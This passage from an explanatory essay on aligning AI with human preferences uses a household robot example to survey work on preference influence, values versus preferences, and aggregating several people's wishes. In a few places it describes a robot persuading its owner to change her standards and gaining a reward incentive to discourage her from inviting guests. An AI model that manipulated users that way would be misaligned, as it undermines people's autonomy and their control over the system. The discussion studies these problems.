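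Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that a system should improve a person's well-being within limits. For example, it shouldn't set her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments, or lead her somewhere she would later regret. The second limit wouldn't protect the owner with the crumbs, because she has no regrets once the robot has persuaded her. They also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's beliefs and preferences, but somebody has to choose that limit, and so far they offer only a mathematical sketch.

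Carroll and colleagues use small, invented examples and assume that the designer knows every standard the person might hold and how each arises. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

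In the table of scores, each standard was a list of numbers to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI system should use preferences as evidence of what matters to someone instead of trying to maximise them.

They model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs those values against each other given the circumstances, and then decides. On this account, an owner who minds crumbs only before guests come always has the same values, but gives hospitality more weight when guests are due.

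Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. The owner may be unable to say whether she prefers a quiet evening or a clean floor. If she valued them exactly equally, a slightly cleaner floor would make her choose the clean floor, but she may still be unable to choose. A single reward score can't represent this, and the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two options nearly equal scores based on her hesitation.

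Letting the reward function vary with circumstances can also give the robot an incentive to influence those circumstances. If it gets more reward on ordinary evenings than when guests are coming, it has an incentive to discourage her from inviting anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between circumstances, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

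They propose instead to align an AI system with standards for its role. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the person wants, helps her understand hard choices, and then leaves those choices to her. A good assistant also respects her deeper values, lets them develop without manipulating them, and doesn't harm other people for her sake.

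Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a good assistant still has to know what its owner likes, and they accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Tidying a living room is usually such a task. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to what a robot may do to raise its score, and leaves most methods for learning what "clean" means unaffected.

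Others still aim to satisfy preferences, but the ones a person would have if she were better informed. This works for an owner who would give up bleach if she knew what it was doing to her floor. It doesn't help when she comes to care less about housework, because neither her old standard nor her new one is better informed than the other.

The ideal of a good assistant also leaves much open to interpretation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer descriptions of what people value, which it calls "thick models of value". Kanwal and Tran object that it describes the intended result but not how to train or control a system to produce it.

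### Two standards in one home

Researchers often design experiments to avoid disagreement. The CLIPR paper replaced the disagreeing annotators of its kitchen dataset with one imaginary person who followed 57 rules, much as it had done with Housekeep.

A household robot that pools everyone's verdicts may end up following whoever complains most. Suppose the owner calls rooms with crumbs messy eight times and her husband calls them clean twice. If the robot treats all ten verdicts as coming from one person who makes one mistake in ten, it concludes by odds of more than 500,000 to 1 that the household minds crumbs, and it counts both of the husband's verdicts as mistakes.

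Giving everyone an equal say creates a different problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that training one reward model on several people's comparisons is equivalent to using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose three housemates can have the bathroom cleaned with bleach, cleaned with soap or left alone. Two of them rank the options in that order, but would be almost as happy with soap. The third has asthma and ranks them in reverse. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, bleach gets 4 points, soap 3 and leaving the bathroom alone 2. The robot uses bleach, because the rankings don't record how much worse bleach is for the third housemate.

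Averaging scores instead of ranks would account for how strongly people feel, provided that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Even then, the option with the best average can be very bad for one person. If three people each score rearranging the kitchen at +2 and a blind housemate scores it at −5, the average is still positive, which favours rearranging it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving priority to the people worst affected, or giving some people a veto. Either could protect the housemate with asthma, though a veto could also let one fussy person stop all the cleaning. The researchers prefer standards that the people concerned negotiate. A household might agree that the kitchen follows the strictest standard, that each bedroom follows its occupant's, and that the robot asks the owner before throwing anything away.

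When the household hasn't discussed a case, the robot could estimate what its members would agree to if they did, which is called *virtual bargaining*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles more easily than on how to compare everyone's preferences, but they are writing about AI in society as a whole and don't test the idea in homes. The robot should also tell everyone what it has assumed, because someone who rarely gives it feedback may not accept the terms.
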